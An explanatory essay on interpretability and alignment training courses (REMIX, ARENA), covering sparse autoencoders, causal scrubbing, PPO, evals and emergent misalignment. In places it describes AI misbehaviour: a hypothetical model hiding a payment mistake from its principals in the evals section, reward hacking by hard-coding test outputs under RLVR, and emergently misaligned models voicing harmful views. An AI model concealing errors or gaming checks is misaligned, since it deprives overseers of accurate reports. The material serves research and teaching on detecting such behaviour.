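Suppose a layer has two numbers to represent three features. It can give the features directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the layer contains (1, 0). To read off a feature, we multiply each of the layer's numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction and add the results, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When the first two features are both present, the layer contains (0.5, 0.87) and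 the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. The scheme works well as long as features rarely occur together, which is true of most properties of text.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to turn a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then rebuild the activations from them. Its loss is the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the latents, so that only a few are active at once. Researchers hope that each latent will match one feature. Anthropic reported in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that it used an SAE in 2023 to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

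The penalty trains the latent to activate slightly too weakly. Suppose the activations are (1, 0), one latent f has exactly the right direction, and the loss is (1 − f)² + 0.1f. Perfect reconstruction, f = 1, gives a loss of 0.1, but f = 0.95 gives a lower loss of 0.0025 + 0.095 = 0.0975.

*Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders* (McDougall, 2024), a set of exercises by ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, starts by having participants train a tiny network to represent five features in fewer than five dimensions. They then train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on that network until they recover all five features. Next, they load pretrained SAEs for real language models and write the code behind a "dashboard", a page that summarises when a latent is active. They also search for latents involved in the IOI task, and study or train SAEs on several small models.

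This work teaches people to use research software and to read the measurements that show whether training is going well. But the toy network gives a false sense of security, because the participant made its five features and can check that the SAE found them. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so the evidence for a latent is usually that it helps reconstruct the activations and that someone can think of a sensible name for it. How much that evidence is worth is a research question that the exercises can't answer.

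### Linear probes

A linear probe is simpler than an SAE because the researcher decides in advance what to look for. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. With weights of 2 and −1 and a threshold of 0, activations of 0.8 and 0.3 give 1.3, which the probe might label "true". Activations of 0.1 and 0.9 give −0.7, which it would then label "false". The researcher finds the weights by training on labelled examples.

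In *New ARENA material*, McDougall (2026) announced exercises in which participants replicate *The Geometry of Truth* and Apollo Research's work on detecting deception with probes. *The Geometry of Truth*, by Marks and Tegmark, found a clear linear pattern in how models represent true and false statements. The connection to safety is easier to see here than in the IOI exercise, since a reliable deception probe would be useful immediately.

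A probe can show that information is present in the activations without showing that the model uses it. In *Interpretability*, a lecture for students, Minneker (2026) distinguishes between the representational evidence that probes provide and the causal evidence that patching provides. A participant can test whether the model uses the information by shifting the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's answers change. The training labels can also cause problems. If the true sentences in the training set are also shorter, the probe may have learned to detect length. Deception is even harder to label correctly, because someone has to decide which of a model's answers were deceptive before training the probe.

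### Attribution graphs and activation oracles

McDougall's 2026 material added two tools. One is the attribution graph, a diagram of how a model produced its answer to one prompt. Its nodes include the input tokens, the active latents and the possible outputs, and its edges show how much each node contributed to later ones. The latents often come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input.

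The program can calculate an edge by multiplying the strength of the earlier latent by the gradient of the later latent with respect to it. If a latent has a strength of 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6. Another latent with a strength of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.1 contributes only 0.05. There may be very many edges, so the program prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and edges that matter most for the answer.

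Participants write all of this themselves, including the hooks, the backward passes and the pruning, before switching to circuit-tracer, a library that does the same thing and makes it easier to test the graph by intervening on the model. Interpreting the graph is harder than building it, because a graph built on transcoders describes an approximation of the model on one prompt, and a tidy diagram may leave out whatever made the model behave unexpectedly.

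An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about a model's activations. The exercises closely follow the developers' demonstration. Participants also write the central function themselves, starting from the base model and the small set of extra weights that turn it into an oracle. They assemble the prompt and use a hook to insert the activations at the right place. In another part, they apply oracles to models that became broadly misaligned after further training, and use the answers to work out what the training changed.

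The coding skills are the same as in the patching exercises, since both involve moving a tensor from one run of a model into another. Interpreting the result is different because an oracle's answer is text from a language model, which can be fluent and wrong, whereas a patching score is a measurement. If a model's training history is public, participants can check the answer against what they already know, but oracles would be most useful for models whose answers nobody can check this way.

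### Doing the exercises with a language model

ARENA used to recommend that participants write their solutions without an AI coding assistant, because details such as the matrix multiplications in attention help people understand how a model works. In *New ARENA material*, McDougall now leans towards advising more people to go through the exercises quickly with a language model and write out only those that seem worthwhile. He thinks the course still offers things that an assistant and a paper don't, including tested code and explanations of how each method fits into the field.

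He also added exercises about how research goes wrong. In one, the participant has to find out why an attempt at steering failed. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its activations. Diagnosing the failure is closer to ordinary research than finding an induction head, even though the person who set the problem knows the answer.

The change has weakened the IOI exercise most. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a reply in which GPT-5, asked about the circuit, correctly describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads, although it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood. Because a model can now recite the answer, a correct list of heads is poor evidence that a participant found them by experiment. For better evidence, a teacher could hand out a sentence that GPT-2 small gets wrong and ask why, since the published circuit would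 usually get it right.

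## REMIX: a month of interpretability research for newcomers

REMIX, the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, ran in the winter of 2022–23. Newcomers spent one week on exercises with known answers and then at least three weeks on research, in which Redwood asked them to explain behaviours of language models that nobody had explained yet.

Nadeau and colleagues announced the programme in October 2022. They planned to bring 30 to 50 people to Berkeley, most of them in December or January, and preferred applicants who could stay longer than a month. The number who came is uncertain, because Redwood Research doesn't give one on its page about REMIX, and the anonymous critics who later wrote that 30 to 50 people took part may have been repeating the planned figure.

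Applicants needed Python, linear algebra and some familiarity with PyTorch, which MLAB had not required, but no experience of interpretability. Anyone who didn't know the transformer had to build one beforehand. Redwood was especially keen on people who had done empirical science of any kind, including biology and economics, because participants would spend most of their time designing experiments and interpreting the results. It selected participants with a form, a programming test and an interview.

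Redwood also paid participants for their time, but one young software developer complained that nobody with a normal job could take a month or two off. Participants didn't have to bring a research idea, since Redwood's staff would direct the work by default. A few people would arrive early, stay for about two months and advise the others as team leaders.

Redwood had one detailed account of a behaviour in GPT-2 small, the Bob-and-Alice circuit, and hoped REMIX would show how far the findings applied to other tasks or models. It also wanted to find people to hire, and to practise running a large research project in case alignment ever needed a huge one.

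### The training week

The first week followed MLAB's format, and Redwood published this approximate plan:

- **Monday:** Learn Redwood's software for taking a model apart, for example by reading off the output of one attention head or changing it.
- **Tuesday:** Reproduce known results about induction heads in a small language model.
- **Wednesday:** Test explanations of the same heads with causal scrubbing.
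- **Thursday:** Reproduce some of Redwood's causal scrubbing results on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced.
- **Friday:** Reproduce part of the Bob-and-Alice study.

The step from Tuesday to Wednesday is the most interesting part of the plan. Participants would first confirm the standard account of induction heads, which is where most exercises stop. They would then apply a further test, and Redwood already knew that the simple version of the account did badly on it.

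From the second week, small groups investigated model behaviours they had chosen, probably in GPT-2 small, and spent the rest of their time presenting results and criticising other groups' findings.

### Why Redwood thought the research could run in parallel

Before 2022, Redwood had doubted that a large group could do this research reliably, because the field had no agreed standard of evidence. To assess an explanation, a reviewer had to understand it and the behaviour in depth, then rely on their own judgement. A few experienced people could review each other's work this way, but they could hardly do so for a dozen groups of newcomers at once.

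Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) offered a test that a computer could derive from the explanation being tested. Nadeau and colleagues planned to require it for all serious results that participants submitted for internal review, though participants could explore with any method. The test can reject an explanation but cannot confirm one. Redwood still expected it to make reviewing much faster.

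### Causal scrubbing, step by step

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes the method as a test of claims about what information each part of a model contains and how the model combines it. If an explanation implies that two activations carry the same relevant information, swapping them should not harm the model's performance.

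Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to say whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher believes that part A of the network checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the two answers. Part C also feeds into D, but the researcher thinks it is irrelevant. The test has four steps:

1. Draw the explanation as a graph. One box asks whether the first number is above 3, another asks the same about the second, and arrows lead from both to a box that asks whether either is.
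2. Match the boxes to A, B and D. C has no box, which amounts to a claim that it doesn't matter.
3. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7), and work backwards from the output, replacing activations at random wherever the explanation allows it.
4. Compare the network's output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7), and repeat the process for many inputs.

In the third step, the explanation allows D to take its value from any other input with the answer yes, such as (8, 0, 4), because the right answer for (5, 6, 7) is yes. For (8, 0, 4), A's check should give yes and B's should give no. A can therefore take its activation from any input whose first number is above 3, such as (9, 1, 2), and B from any input whose second number is not above 3, such as (7, 2, 5). C can take its activation from any input. Even inside A, only the 9 is supposed to matter, so the other two numbers that reach A come from another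 random input.

D now receives values computed from different inputs. If the explanation is right, D still outputs yes. If A actually responds to the sum of the first two numbers, or C carries part of the answer, the network will start making mistakes. In the bracket experiment, Redwood combined up to 51 different inputs in one run.

The swaps use activations from real inputs, not zeros or averages, so each part still receives the sort of values it normally would. They remove only the connection between those values and the particular input.

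The score is the share of performance that survives. Suppose the network's loss is 0.2, the loss of a baseline that knows nothing about the input is 0.7, and the loss after scrubbing is 0.3. The score is

(0.7 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%.

A scrubbed loss of 0.8 would give −20%, which is worse than the baseline. A high score doesn't necessarily mean an explanation is informative. The explanation "the answer depends on the whole network and the whole input" explains nothing, but it always gets 100% because it allows no swaps.

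### What the test did to Redwood's explanations

Redwood's explanations of the bracket checker scored lower as they became more detailed. The string "())(" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening bracket, but its third character closes a bracket that was never opened. Redwood claimed that two heads compared the totals and looked at the first bracket, while a third head looked for errors like the unmatched third character. When the researchers added an account of where the first two heads got their information, the explanation recovered 88%. With an account of the third head instead, it recovered 84%, and with both it recovered 72%. Each added detail permits more swaps, which give the explanation more chances to fail.

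The simple account of induction heads is partly right, but it captured only 35% of what made the heads useful to a two-layer model. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by expanding the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens and to let information travel along several extra routes.

One of the researchers behind the Bob-and-Alice circuit later tested it in the same way. With the MLPs free to act along every path of the circuit, it kept about 50% of the original logit difference. In a stricter version, which preserved only direct interactions between the heads inside the circuit, it kept 22%. The original study's 87% came from a test that left the circuit itself unchanged, so the figures don't measure quite the same thing. The 50% result also varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points.

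A few months later, Shlegeris wrote in a comment under Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret was having thought he could interpret such scores. A score of 95% would have inclined him to call an explanation basically correct. A much lower score meant that it was partly correct, and he couldn't say whether partly correct explanations would help align a powerful system. He suggested judging an explanation by what people could do with it, such as finding inputs that fool the model.

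The test can also pass a bad explanation. If every sentence in the dataset that repeats a name is also longer than the others, a part that detects length can be mistaken for one that detects repetition. If a researcher leaves out the parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the Bob-and-Alice circuit, the remaining parts may look more complete than they are.

Causal scrubbing never became the common standard Redwood wanted. Shlegeris thought this was because it was annoying to implement and made people's explanations look bad, which he thought they deserved. Another researcher replied that it had worked reasonably well on toy models, including one that did modular arithmetic. Others have since developed related tests and theory. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) found that two published circuits could lose 20% of their connections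 with little effect, so circuits can include unnecessary connections as well as omit necessary ones. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) sets out a general theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network.

### Streetlight interpretability

In his warning about easy behaviours, which Nadeau and colleagues printed in the call for applications, Shlegeris called such work "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is there. He thought it plausible that further examples of such work would become much less useful after another ten or so.

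His counterexample was the choice between "is" and "was", which Greenblatt had been studying in language models with two to four layers. In the podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe what he found after reading a great deal of web text. The models added up small effects from individual words, corrected the total for combinations of words, then made further corrections. Capitalisation sometimes mattered. Greenblatt could list many of these effects but saw no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics without training another model. He concluded that researchers easily mistake one mechanism behind a behaviour for the whole explanation, because an experiment can show that a mechanism contributes without showing how much else does.

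Shlegeris still expected the research to be worth the money and probably the organisers' time. But he admitted that they decided to go ahead partly because of what he called more boring considerations, such as training people and learning to run large projects. Those are fair reasons to run a training programme, but they are less reassuring to an applicant who has just read that the results might be important discoveries.

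One REMIX training document advised participants to look for behaviours that a simple algorithm handles much better than memorised word statistics do, since such an algorithm is easier to find inside the model. This is sensible advice for someone with three weeks, but it favours behaviours that are easier to explain, so any successes the groups had provide little evidence about how many behaviours can be explained.

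The same document taught some things that a replication doesn't. The Bob-and-Alice researchers had known that one group of heads directed another group's attention, but not what information it passed on. It might have been the name itself, its position in the sentence, or how far back it was. In ordinary examples, all of these pick out the same word. The document told participants to write new sentences in which they pick out different words, then patch activations between sentences to see which one the model uses. It also recommended settling on a precise explanation early, because that would be easier to prove wrong.

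Shlegeris's doubts grew while REMIX was running. He remembers walking around the empty classroom where he gave talks, during a week-long break in December 2022, and wondering whether mechanistic interpretability made sense. For most of the practical uses he and Greenblatt later considered, there seemed to be an easier method that didn't require a human-readable explanation of the model.

### A circuit for "greater than"

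The best-documented result of REMIX is a study of how GPT-2 small compares numbers. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Across 10,000 sentences, the model assigned valid years a total probability that was on average 81.7 percentage points higher than that of invalid years.

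To find the parts responsible, they gave selected parts of the model a version of the sentence in which the start year ended in 01. A part that raises the probability of later years would then favour everything after 01, including wrong answers such as 15. In the resulting circuit, seven attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the last four MLPs use it to make later years more likely. No single neuron in the MLP they examined most closely could make the comparison, but the ten most important neurons together could do so roughly.

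When every part outside the circuit received the 01 sentence, the model kept a difference of 72.7 points, about 89% of the original. When the circuit received the 01 sentence and everything else received the real one, the difference fell to −36.6, so the model mostly preferred invalid years. This is a demanding test, but it is only half of causal scrubbing. It replaces the activations that should be irrelevant if the explanation is right, but doesn't swap the ones that should be equivalent.

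The circuit also explained some mistakes. Asked to fill in the start year of a war that ended in 1732, the model still rates years after 1732 as more likely, and Hanna and colleagues found that it was using the same circuit. They couldn't establish, however, how the MLPs made the comparison. The model's internal representations put the years in order, which seemed a promising explanation, but removing that ordering made little difference. The MLPs might just contain a memorised table of which years come after which.

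This is good evidence that REMIX could lead to real research, but weaker evidence that a month of training turns a beginner into a researcher. Hanna was at the University of Amsterdam and had already co-written a paper on probing language models. Variengien, who supervised the project during an internship at Redwood, had helped find the Bob-and-Alice circuit. Hanna and Liu ran the first experiments. Hanna then ran the final ones and drafted the paper, which came out in May 2023. Redwood kept paying for computing and travel after the programme ended.

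There is less public record of the other groups' work. *Mech Interp Project Advising Call* is a recording Nanda published of his conversation with Tessa Barton and Kushal Jain about memorisation in GPT-2 small, one of several calls he held with REMIX teams. He considers detailed feedback from someone more experienced one of the best ways to improve at research. If participants worked in groups of two or three, the planned numbers would have produced about 10 to 25 projects, but there is no public list of their outcomes.

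### The critique of 2023 and the problem of supervision

In spring 2023, a group of anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood. They had heard in conversations that many REMIX projects lacked adequate research mentorship and had failed in predictable, avoidable ways. They also said that Redwood didn't intend to pursue this line of research for more than another six months, and asked whether the programme had been justified even on optimistic assumptions. Both complaints reflected a more general one, that Redwood had expanded quickly with few senior machine-learning researchers.

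Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied that he shared many of the critics' concerns. He thought Redwood's most important error was trying to grow too fast, which put pressure on inexperienced managers, and he expected a smaller staff to be better managed. He didn't discuss the mentoring at REMIX. He considered causal scrubbing Redwood's most significant output, and substantially more important than the Bob-and-Alice study, which the critics preferred. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, objected that the critics' way of judging research would make any ambitious programme look bad early on. He also rated Shlegeris as highly as a research scientist at a top university, though weaker at experiments.

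The critics were right that Redwood was leaving this line of research, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt confirm that they were already pessimistic about it before REMIX began. This matters more for what participants could do next than for the skills they learned. Redwood had advertised the programme partly as a way to find people to hire, but participants could no longer count on it to keep using the methods they had just learned.

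The complaint about mentorship is plausible but harder to check, because the critics named no projects and relied on private conversations. Even with good supervision, many groups would have failed to find a neat circuit if Shlegeris was right that most behaviours come from huge numbers of small correlations. A good supervisor might still have noticed the problem sooner and moved them to another question.

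Redwood's plan for parallel research seems to have underestimated this part of the work. An automatic test can show that a group's explanation recovers 35%, but the group still has to decide whether to look for a missing head, write better sentences or give up on the behaviour. A week of replications gives people little practice at making these decisions. In the project that produced a paper, someone who had recently made the same decisions on the same model was there to help.

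## ARENA's syllabus from its first run to 2026

ARENA consists mostly of exercises, with a project in the last week, which roughly reverses REMIX's proportions. Its organisers built on two earlier courses, Jacob Hilton's deep-learning curriculum and MLAB. Hilton's curriculum was a sequence of papers and exercises on topics relevant to aligning language models. He expected most newcomers to find it hard, especially without a mentor. MLAB had offered much more help.

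ARENA's first run drew heavily on both courses. For the second, in May and June 2023, the organisers also used feedback from the first, according to *ARENA 2.0*. Of all the weeks, the first draws most on MLAB. When someone who had taken another bootcamp based on MLAB asked which parts to skip, ARENA replied that the first weeks of the two programmes matched quite closely. ARENA's additions included PyTorch Lightning, a library that handles routine parts of training, and advice on debugging and using GPT while programming.

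The table shows how the organisers divided the time in later runs. The figures for the third run are the planned ones.

| Part of the course | 2.0, May–June 2023 | 3.0, January 2024 | 4.0, September 2024 | 7.0, January 2026 | 8.0, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 5 days | 5 days, optional from now on | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week |
| Transformers and interpretability | 8 days | 5 days | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week, with new exercises on probes, activation oracles and attribution graphs |
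| Reinforcement learning | 7 days | 5 days | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week, with rewards from automatic checks added |
| Training at scale | 4 days | Cut | None | None | None |
| Evals | None | None | 1 week, new | 1 week | 1 week, with AI control added |
| Alignment science | None | None | None | None | Five new sets of exercises, but no week of their own |
| Final project | About 6 days | 5 days, to replicate a paper | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |

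### Training at scale goes and evals arrive

The chapter on training at scale covered GPUs and how to divide a model or its data among several of them, topics MLAB had also taught. Participants in 2023 gave it a median of 5 out of 10 for structure, the lowest of any chapter. Some complained that the ready-made libraries they had used hid the details they wanted to understand. The organisers decided to drop the chapter and move its most important parts into others. They also shortened the course from six weeks to four for the third run, which would have required cuts anyway.

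The cut made sense for people who planned to study small models, which fit on one GPU, but it was a loss for anyone hoping to work as an engineer on large models. Participants had said they would have struggled to learn the subject without ARENA.

ARENA added evals later. In September 2023 the organisers listed them as a subject for a later run, along with attacks on models and ways of supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. They waited because they wanted to work with experts first, and because they worried that good public teaching material on any of these subjects might also help people make AI more capable. The worry is reasonable for evals, since someone who learns to get the best performance out of a model for a safety test can use the same skill to build a product.

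A new team added the evals week in September 2024. According to ARENA, evals had become a crucial field of AI safety and the team knew of no high-quality teaching material on them. The evals week originally came before the reinforcement learning week, but the organisers had swapped the two by the sixth run.

### Reinforcement learning, from slot machines to chatbots

The reinforcement learning exercises in the *ARENA 2.0* materials begin with the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The agent, the program that chooses which machine to play, keeps a running average of each machine's payouts. If a machine's first two payouts average 4 and the third is 10, the new average is 4 + (10 − 4)/3 = 6. An agent that always plays the machine with the highest average may never discover that a machine with an unlucky start is better, so programmers make it choose at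 random some of the time.

In CartPole, a standard test problem, each choice affects the next, unlike on a slot machine. The agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and earns a point for every moment the pole stays up. The value of a push therefore includes the points expected later, as in MLAB's exercises, and a form of the Bellman equation is used to calculate it. In a very small game, the agent can keep these values in a table. The cart's position and speed and the pole's angle can vary continuously, so participants replace the table with a deep Q-network. *ARENA learning experience*, one person's record of studying the materials alone in 2023, lists seven hours for this exercise out of 16 for the whole chapter.

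Policy gradient methods directly adjust the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Every score in CartPole is positive, so a method that used the raw score would treat every push as a success. Participants instead compare the score with a second network's prediction. If the network predicted 20 more points and the agent earned 22, the push has an advantage of 2.

Suppose both pushes had a probability of 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the update raises the chosen push's logit by 0.1 × 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1 and lowers the other's by the same amount. The chosen push now has a probability of about 0.55.

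After that update, the recorded games come from a policy that the agent no longer uses. Playing new games for every update is slow, but repeated updates on the same games can push the policy too far on the strength of a few lucky results. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) reuses each batch several times and limits how much any one action can contribute. For each recorded action, the program calculates a ratio r, the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the agent chose it. With A for the advantage, PPO maximises

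L = average of min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where the average is over the recorded actions and ε is a small number that the programmer chooses. The clip function replaces any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε, and any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε.

If the probability of a push has risen from 0.4 to 0.6, then r = 1.5. With A = 2 and ε = 0.2, the first expression is 1.5 × 2 = 3 and the second is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. PPO uses the smaller value, 2.4. Raising the probability further wouldn't change this value, so the push no longer affects the update. Its ratio can still change because other actions in the batch alter the same weights.

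The minimum matters most for bad actions. If A = −2 and r is still 1.5, the two expressions are −3 and −2.4, and PPO uses −3. This result still depends on r, so training can correct a bad push that has become more likely. A participant who left out the minimum and always clipped would get −2.4 here whatever happened to r, so training could not correct the mistake from that example. If r has already fallen to 0.5, the expressions are −1 and −1.6, and PPO uses −1.6, which stops it from making the bad push even rarer on the same evidence.

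At the end of the chapter, participants apply PPO to transformers like the ones they built the week before. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. PPO then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data, so the program subtracts a penalty when the trained language model moves away from the original. Suppose an answer has a reward of 3, and the trained model is e⁴ (about 55) times as likely to write it as the original was. If the programmer multiplies the exponent by 0.1 to get the penalty, the final reward is 3 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.6.

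David Quarel, the head teaching assistant, wrote new exercises on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the eighth run. In RLVR, a program checks the model's answer, for instance by comparing it with the solution to a maths problem or running tests on code. This avoids the mistakes of a reward model, but the rewards can still be faulty, since a model might pass the tests by hard-coding the expected outputs instead of solving the task.

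For the ninth run, ARENA also listed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't use PPO's second network. The language model writes several answers to the same problem, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of four answers are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If all four answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

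The same list leaves out deep Q-learning, which was a topic in the eighth run. Such lists may be incomplete, but ARENA now clearly gives more of the week to training language models and less to playing games. It calls RLHF the "dominant alignment method used today", and in this part of the course participants practise changing a model's behaviour on a large scale.

### Writing and running an eval

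In the evals week, participants write a multiple-choice test and run it on current models. They begin with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could cause harm. For example, a participant might imagine a company that uses a language model to keep its accounts. The model pays the wrong supplier and leaves the mistake out of its report, so nobody knows and the losses grow. The participant would then write a test of how readily a model hides its own mistakes from the people it works for.

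The participant then writes a specification that defines what counts as hiding a mistake. A model that never noticed the wrong payment hasn't hidden anything, so each question has to make clear that the model knows about it. Honesty should also have some downside, or nearly every model will choose it. In one possible question, the monthly report is due, nobody else has noticed the payment, and admitting it will delay an important order. The model can either report the mistake or leave it out and promise to fix it later.

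Writing hundreds of these questions by hand would take days, so participants build a pipeline that uses a language model to write them. They give the model the specification and some good examples, and ask for new questions set in places such as hospitals, warehouses and schools. They then prompt a model to grade each question against the specification, and the program discards those with low grades. The participant still has to read a sample, because a model can give high grades to questions that share a flaw. For example, if the honest answer is always A, a model that favours A will look honest unless the answers are shuffled.

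Participants run the finished test in Inspect, an open-source library from the UK AI Security Institute. An Inspect task combines the questions, a procedure for putting them to a model and a rule for scoring the replies, so the same test can run on several models.

Suppose one model hides the mistake in 30 of 200 questions, or 15%. The standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary with a different sample of questions, is

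√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 10% to 20%. A second model hides the mistake in 24 questions, or 12%. The three-point gap is smaller than its standard error, about 3.4 points if we treat the two results as independent, so the participant shouldn't report that the second model is more honest. The real uncertainty is probably larger. If the generating model wrote 200 variations on ten situations, the test contains much less information than 200 unrelated questions would.

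The test is also limited because it records only what a model says it would do, and adding more questions won't change that. Later in the week, participants build agents, programs that let a language model act, see the result and choose what to do next. They also learn to write the scaffold, the code that gives the agent its instructions, tools and memory. A poor scaffold can make a model look safer than it is. If the agent never receives the error messages from its commands, it may fail at a dangerous task that the same model could do with better tools.

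Participants in the first evals week liked the work on threat models and on dangerous capabilities in agents but found bugs in the code. ARENA decided to spend less time on writing prompts by hand and more on agents and the software for running tests. ARENA reported that participants in the eighth run still found the evals week less polished than earlier ones, and that some wanted clearer guidance on baselines, statistical significance and what separates a strong eval from a weak one.

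Part of the difficulty is that someone who has written a new eval has no published answer to compare it with, unlike someone looking for an induction head, who knows where the stripe should appear in the attention pattern. This makes the week's exercises less satisfying but closer to the job they prepare people for.

In its eighth run, ARENA added material by James Hindmarch, the programme lead, on AI control. It had advertised control as an option for the seventh run, but control doesn't appear among the topics covered in that run. Participants liked the new material, and one of their most frequent requests was for deeper treatment of control.

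### Alignment science

McDougall's new chapter on alignment science is the largest addition since the evals week. It has five sets of exercises, each meant to take one or two days, as ARENA announced after the seventh run:

- **Emergent misalignment:** why training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general.
- **Science of misalignment:** how to work out why a model misbehaved, for instance whether it was pursuing a goal or had misread its instructions.
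- **Interpreting reasoning models:** how to study models that write out long reasoning before they answer.
- **LLM psychology and thought anchors:** how to study a language model's traits, and which sentences in its reasoning matter most.
- **Investigator agents:** how to use one AI system to search for bad behaviour in another.

A thought anchor is a sentence in a model's reasoning that strongly affects what follows. To test a sentence, a researcher can have the model continue from that point many times, both with the sentence and with a different one in its place. If 80 of 100 continuations reach the original answer with the sentence and only 30 do without it, the sentence has a large effect. The method resembles activation patching, except that the researcher replaces text and doesn't need to look inside the model.

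The set on emergent misalignment starts from a surprising result. Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, describes how models trained further on examples of insecure code then expressed harmful views on unrelated subjects, including sympathy for Nazism. Evans suggests that the training rewarded malicious behaviour in one area and applied no pressure to stay aligned in others.

McDougall based most of the exercises on work by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who made the effect much easier to study. They found it in a model with half a billion weights, which is far more practical for a class than the 32-billion-weight model used in earlier experiments. Their improved models also gave coherent answers 99% of the time, up from 67%. An incoherent answer, such as a page of broken code in reply to a question about dinner, is a malfunction, and counting it as misaligned would exaggerate the effect.

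According to *New ARENA material*, the set also teaches the basics of working with model organisms, which are deliberately flawed models. The basic experiment compares a model before and after further training. A researcher asks both versions the same questions, all unrelated to that training, and has another model grade every answer once for coherence and once for alignment. The result is the share of answers that are both coherent and misaligned. The evals week teaches some of the same skills, including checking the grader's work.

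Turner and colleagues also produced the effect with a very small change to the model. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. A 768 by 768 table of weights has 589,824 numbers. The smallest LoRA adapter, called rank 1, represents a change to the whole table with two lists of 768 numbers, one for reading the input and one for writing the output, for a total of 1,536.

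Suppose such an adapter has the reading list (1, 2) and the writing list (3, −1). If the input is (2, 1), the adapter multiplies each number by the matching number in the reading list and adds the results, which gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. It then adds 4 × (3, −1) = (12, −4) to the layer's output. For the input (1, 0), it adds 1 × (3, −1) = (3, −1). The adapter always adds along the same direction, (3, −1), and the input determines only the amount.

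This gives an experimenter a specific hypothesis to test. If the adapter causes the bad answers by adding that direction, removing it from the altered model's activations should stop them, and adding it to the original model might produce them. Such a result would be causal evidence about a behaviour that safety researchers want to prevent, but it wouldn't explain why training on one kind of bad example produced this direction and not a narrower one.

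ARENA participants were working on emergent misalignment before there were any exercises on it. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues (2025) replicated the effect during the capstone week and then tried to reverse it. They made two datasets, one of dangerous medical diagnoses and one of questions and answers that were optimistic about the future with AI. They report that further training on the optimistic answers returned the misaligned models to their original levels of alignment. The training might have undone the general misalignment, or it might only have taught the models to sound pleasant about AI. Testing the models on subjects far from AI would help to tell which.

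All five exercise sets would take five to ten days, and the eighth run had no extra week for them. Participants praised the exercises, although some sets took longer than a day. For the ninth run, ARENA added work on reasoning models and model organisms to the interpretability week, when people were already falling behind.

### Less time for interpretability, and different uses for it

In 2023, ARENA's organisers thought interpretability took up too much of the course. It was a good subject to teach because researchers get quick feedback, need little computing power or background knowledge, and can choose from many open problems. But the organisers suspected that newcomers were drawn to it partly because ARENA and others had produced so much teaching material on it. They planned to broaden the course, starting with ways of using a model's internals for something other than explanation, such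 as steering vectors, which ARENA announced for the third run.

In the second run, transformers and interpretability took up eight of the 19 days (42%) not spent on the fundamentals or the final project. The share rose to half in the plan for the third run, because ARENA had dropped training at scale without replacing it. Adding a week on evals lowered the share to a third, where it has stayed. Participants spend part of that time building a transformer, which they need for the other weeks too.

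Participants haven't agreed on whether a third is the right share for interpretability. ARENA reported that some participants in the sixth run, in September 2025, wanted two weeks on it. Less than a year later, a single participant in the eighth run asked whether the course should put less emphasis on it, given the industry's changing priorities. Interpretability was still the most popular week in both 2026 runs, but popularity is weak evidence of what will be useful at work, particularly when the exercises are as well tested as these.

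The question also reflected a change among interpretability researchers. By the end of 2022, Shlegeris and Greenblatt had lost confidence in detailed explanations of models. In 2025 and 2026 more of the field turned to practical uses, such as detecting deception or finding out how further training has changed a model. "Pragmatic interpretability", now a topic at ARENA, means starting from such a problem and using the simplest method that works, even if it doesn't explain how the model works. The 2026 exercises on deception probes and activation oracles fit this approach. The topic list for ARENA's ninth run includes steering vectors and probes but drops superposition and sparse autoencoders, which were on the list for the eighth.

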